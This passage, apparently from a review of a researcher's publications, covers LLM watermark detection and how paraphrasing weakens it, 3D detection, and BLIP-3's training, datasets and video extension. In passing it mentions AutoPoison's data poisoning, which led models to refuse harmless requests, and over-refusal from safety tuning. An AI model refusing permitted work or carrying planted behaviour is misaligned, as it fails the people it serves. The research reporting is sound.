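Machine-written text can also spoil training data without an attacker, by filling the web. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason for detecting it, along with spam and fake reviews. Shu is fourth of ten authors on the paper, which appeared in 2024 at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. A detector of machine-written text would not have singled out AutoPoison's poisoned examples, because GPT-4 wrote the clean answers too.

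The watermark is a statistical bias in the choice of words. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding token to select a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, the "green" list, and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists without access to the model and count the green tokens. If the lists cover a fraction γ of the vocabulary and a text of T tokens contains s green ones, the score is

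z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Most of the experiments use γ = 0.25, so about a quarter of the tokens in an ordinary text are green. Suppose that paraphrasing has weakened a watermark until only 33% of the tokens are green. A 200-token text would then have 66 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance, which gives a z of 2.6. An 800-token text would have 264, compared with 200 expected by chance, which gives a z of 5.2. A detector that wrongly flags at most one human text in 100,000 requires a z of about 4.3, so it would detect only the longer text. Paraphrasing therefore mainly raises the amount of text the detector needs, as long as some of the original phrases survive.

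The paper reports most results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one; guessing gives 0.5. Without rewriting, AUC was above 0.999. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or a specialised paraphrasing model, it was still above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. These figures are good for tracking machine-written text across the web, but an AUC of 0.9 is far too low to justify accusing a student of cheating.

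People were better at removing the watermark. Fourteen graduate students rewrote passages to remove it, competing for three $100 gift certificates. The detector still found the watermark in their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

Hiding watermarked passages inside human writing also made the watermark harder to detect. When a quarter of a 600-token text was watermarked, AUC fell below 0.85 in one set of results, although the paper's summary gives a figure above 0.95 for a similar case. The gap probably comes from a different detector or number of inserted passages. One detector looks for the most suspicious stretch of a document, which helps when most of the text is human.

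Watermarking detected machine text in these mixed documents better than the other methods tested. On machine paraphrases, storing everything a model writes and searching the store worked as well or better. Both methods need the cooperation of the model's owner, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can break a watermark. Their tests assume that the person rewriting the text doesn't know the rule behind the green lists. The figures date from 2023, and a stronger paraphrasing model than GPT-3.5 might leave fewer of the original phrases for a detector to find.

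## Work at Salesforce on 3D detection and multimodal models

### Small objects in 3D scans

A 3D scan of a room is a point cloud, an unordered set of points with three coordinates each. A 3D detector predicts a labelled box around every object in the cloud. In *Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Attention for 3D Object Detection*, Shu, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that a leading type of detector did worst on small objects and tried to fix this. Shu is first author of the paper, which came out of the 2022 internship and appeared in 2024 at ICRA, a robotics conference.

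They suspected two causes. First, a scan can contain tens of thousands of points, but these detectors keep only about 1,024 to save computation. An object covered by 200 points in a 40,000-point scan would keep about five. Second, the detector compares each candidate object with points from the whole room, and nothing directs it to the object's own points.

The comparison uses attention, the basic operation of the networks known as transformers. The network computes a query vector q for the candidate, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each point i. It then takes a weighted average of the values:

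Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. Points whose keys match the query get more weight.

Shu and colleagues changed which points enter the average. Their first new layer draws twice as many points from the original scan and estimates each one's features from its three nearest neighbours in the small set. Half of the layer's parallel attention calculations use the small set and half use the denser one, so computation barely increases. At the end of the network, the detector predicts a provisional box for each candidate and runs attention again on the points inside it, so attention for a small object covers only a small region.

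On ScanNetV2, a collection of indoor scans, the two layers raised mean average precision for small objects from 63.1 to 65.6. This score is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. It rose almost as much for medium-sized objects, from 76.6 to 79.0, and from 83.2 to 84.3 for large ones. The layers evidently help with detail in general, but small objects still score almost 19 points lower than large ones.

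The overall gain depends on whether the best scores or the averages are compared. The researchers trained each detector five times and tested each trained copy five times. With the strongest detector and a strict requirement for overlap with the true box, the best score rose from 54.4 to 56.5, while the average rose from 53.6 to 54.8. Shu's CV lists an overall gain of 2.0%, close to the gain in the best score. It also lists a relative gain of 3.5% on small objects, slightly less than the 4.0% calculated from the scores above.

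### How BLIP-3 processes an image

Shu's main project after returning to Salesforce involved the same trade-off between detail and computation. *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (Xue, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a large multimodal model with about 4 billion parameters. The report has 27 authors.

The model's image encoder, SigLIP, takes pictures of 384 × 384 pixels. If a user uploads a 768 × 768 pixel picture of an invoice and asks for the total, shrinking it to that size could make the small print unreadable. The program therefore cuts the picture into four patches and adds a shrunken copy of the whole page to preserve the layout. SigLIP turns each of these five pictures into 729 visual tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words.

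That makes 3,645 tokens, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the input's length. A component called a perceiver resampler therefore reduces each set of 729 tokens to 128. Each of its 128 learned queries uses attention to compute a weighted average of the 729 tokens. The language model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, receives the resulting 640 visual tokens and the question, then generates an answer one token at a time.

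Other models already split large pictures into patches, but BLIP-3's resampler compresses each patch separately. Xue and colleagues also tried compressing all the patches together into one fixed set of tokens. On documents and charts, this worked better than leaving the picture whole but worse than compressing each patch separately. On the CV, Shu takes credit for developing the high-resolution encoding and says that it improved average text-reading performance by over 10%. The BLIP-3 report shows a clear improvement in a graph but gives no percentage to compare with Shu's.

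Compression made the model somewhat worse at reading text. The resampler scored 70.4 in that area, compared with 72.2 for a simpler design that kept about 40% more tokens. Averaged over four areas (general questions, reading text, science and maths, and resistance to hallucination), the resampler was ahead by only 0.2 points. The team chose the resampler mainly because shorter inputs matter when a prompt contains several images.

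### Training stages and safety tuning

In the first stage, the model learned to predict the next piece of text in about 100 billion tokens of mixed text and images. Training updated the resampler and the language model but left SigLIP fixed. Some of the data was web pages and other documents with images in their original places. The rest was single images paired with captions, including two collections the team built for the project. One has 200 million images with the text in them transcribed by software, and the other has 50 million images with the positions of objects marked.

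When preparing the transcriptions, Xue and colleagues removed phrases such as "the text" that the raw captions repeated before each transcribed word, and this improved the model's reading. They suspect that such filler dilutes the training signal from the transcribed words because it is so easy to predict.

The team then instruction-tuned the model on a million publicly available examples covering conversation, charts, documents, science and maths. The Tableau model that Shu worked on used in-house examples instead. In a second round, the team added prompts with several images and mixed in some of the earlier examples so that the model wouldn't get worse at single images.

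The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs came from a public dataset in which several models had answered the same instructions and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The team paired the best and worst answers to each instruction, which gave 62,600 pairs. They also had the model answer from images they had degraded, and used DPO to make those answers less likely, because an answer the model would give without seeing the image clearly is probably a guess.

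The safety tuning used 2,000 examples of unsafe images or requests, covering topics such as privacy, violence, deception and discrimination. Unsafe responses fell from 56.6% to 5.2%, according to the report. That is a large effect for so little data, though it is weaker evidence about kinds of request that the examples don't cover. Safety tuning can also make a model refuse too much, and AutoPoison had shown how readily models learn to refuse harmless requests. To limit this, the team added 5,000 ordinary instruction examples.

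### Results and open release

Xue and colleagues describe the August 2024 model as competitive with open models of similar size. A revised version of the report adds a 14-billion-parameter model and an extra stage of high-resolution pretraining. Xue, Shu and colleagues (2025) published the work as *BLIP-3* in the workshop proceedings of the International Conference on Computer Vision. The revised report includes these scores on four tests with several images per question, where VILA-1.5 is another family of multimodal models:

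| Model | Mantis-Eval | QBench | BLINK | MuirBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5, 3B | 41.9 | 51.7 | 39.8 | 29.2 |
| BLIP-3, 4B, single-image tuning only | 49.3 | 51.9 | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| BLIP-3, 4B, with multi-image tuning | 56.2 | 69.6 | 47.1 | 38.0 |
| VILA-1.5, 13B | 49.3 | 61.2 | 48.1 | 37.7 |
| BLIP-3, 14B, with multi-image tuning | 61.3 | 73.4 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4V | 62.7 | 73.4 | 51.1 | – |

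With multi-image tuning, the small BLIP-3 model beats a VILA model three times its size on three of the four tests. Most of its advantage on QBench comes from that second round of tuning. Pretraining had already included documents with many images, but Xue and colleagues think that tuning on single images weakened what the model had learned from those documents. VILA is the only other open family in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how BLIP-3 ranks among open models generally.

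These scores are now dated. GPT-4V is from 2023, and Salesforce has moved on to models that generate images as well as interpret them. Salesforce's staff profile *Le Xue* links to an article introducing one such family, BLIP3-o, described as "fully open unified multimodal models".

The open release may have been more useful to other researchers than the scores. Salesforce published the base, instruction-tuned and DPO models, along with large training datasets and fine-tuning code. Xue and colleagues contrast this with MM1, which published detailed training experiments but kept its models and data closed.

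Shu reports co-leading both the post-training and the open release. Shu also lists building the post-training code, building an evaluation pipeline that handles video and mixed text and images, and adding BLIP-3 to an outside group's evaluation software. Shu's joint first authorship supports a leading role, but the report doesn't list individual contributions. Salesforce credits Xue with leading research across the xGen-MM projects.

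### Training data for multimodal models

Shu was a middle author on several related projects, three of which produced training data. *MINT-1T* (2024) supplied many of the documents for BLIP-3's pretraining. Anas Awadalla led the MINT-1T project during a Salesforce internship, and Shu is fourth of 14 authors. The dataset has about a trillion text tokens and 3.4 billion images, roughly ten times as many as OBELICS, the largest earlier open dataset of its kind.

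MINT-1T's experiments are better evidence about the variety of its data than about its size, because every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, 10 billion. With eight worked examples per test question, the model trained on OBELICS averaged 63.3. A model trained only on MINT-1T's web pages averaged 63.0, and adding PDFs and scientific papers raised this to 64.6. BLIP-3 doesn't show the value of the full trillion tokens either, since its whole pretraining run used about a tenth as many.

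*BLIP3-KALE* (Awadalla, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which lists Shu third of 16 authors, describes a dataset that supplied some of BLIP-3's captions. Model-written captions usually describe what is visible but leave out facts such as a building's name. The text that websites attach to their images may contain those facts but often describes the image poorly. KALE combines the two in captions for 218 million images. A 17-billion-parameter model and a separate language model produced the first 100 million captions, and a much smaller model trained on those wrote the rest.

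Small models pretrained on KALE averaged 51.96 on ten benchmarks, compared with 49.86 for those pretrained on the original web text. But detailed captions without the added facts reached 51.73, so nearly all of the gain came from better descriptions. The added facts may have helped little because few of the benchmark questions depend on outside knowledge. Awadalla and colleagues warn that the captions still contain invented details, especially for images with a lot of text.

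*ProVision* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), on which Shu is sixth of 14 authors, uses ordinary programs instead of a language model to write the questions and answers for instruction data. It represents each image as a scene graph, a list of its objects with their properties and relations. The programs turn the graph into questions such as "How many red objects are there?" and work out the answers. They produced over 10 million examples, and using these in both pretraining and instruction tuning improved the 4-billion-parameter xGen-MM model by an average of 1.6% on 11 benchmarks.

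A program can't add objects that aren't in the graph, but it will repeat any mistake the graph contains. People annotated some of the graphs by hand, and other models generated the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the hand-annotated graphs usually produced better training data.

### Tool use and video

Shu also co-authored TACO, since retitled *LATTE* (2024), which trains a multimodal model to reason using specialised vision models. It can, for example, have one of them read small text or locate an object, then use the result in its answer. Zixian Ma did most of the work during a Salesforce internship.

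BLIP-3-Video extends BLIP-3 from images to video, where the number of tokens grows even faster. *xGen-MM-Vid (BLIP-3-Video)* (Ryoo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that takes eight frames from each video, which SigLIP turns into 5,832 visual tokens. The resampler cuts these to 1,024, and a new component that works across frames cuts them to 32, compared with 4,608 for Tarsier, a rival model. Shu is sixth of the paper's 12 authors.

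With 32 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions in NExT-QA correctly. Tarsier scored 71.6% with 7 billion parameters and 79.2% with 34 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model's score is impressive given that its video training took about 12 hours, but the test may not require much understanding of events over time. When Ryoo and colleagues gave a version of their model a single frame from each video, it still got 72.8% right. Averaging the frames gave 76.2%, within a point of their best method for combining them. A harder test would use long videos in which the answer depends on a brief event, which a model given only eight frames could miss.
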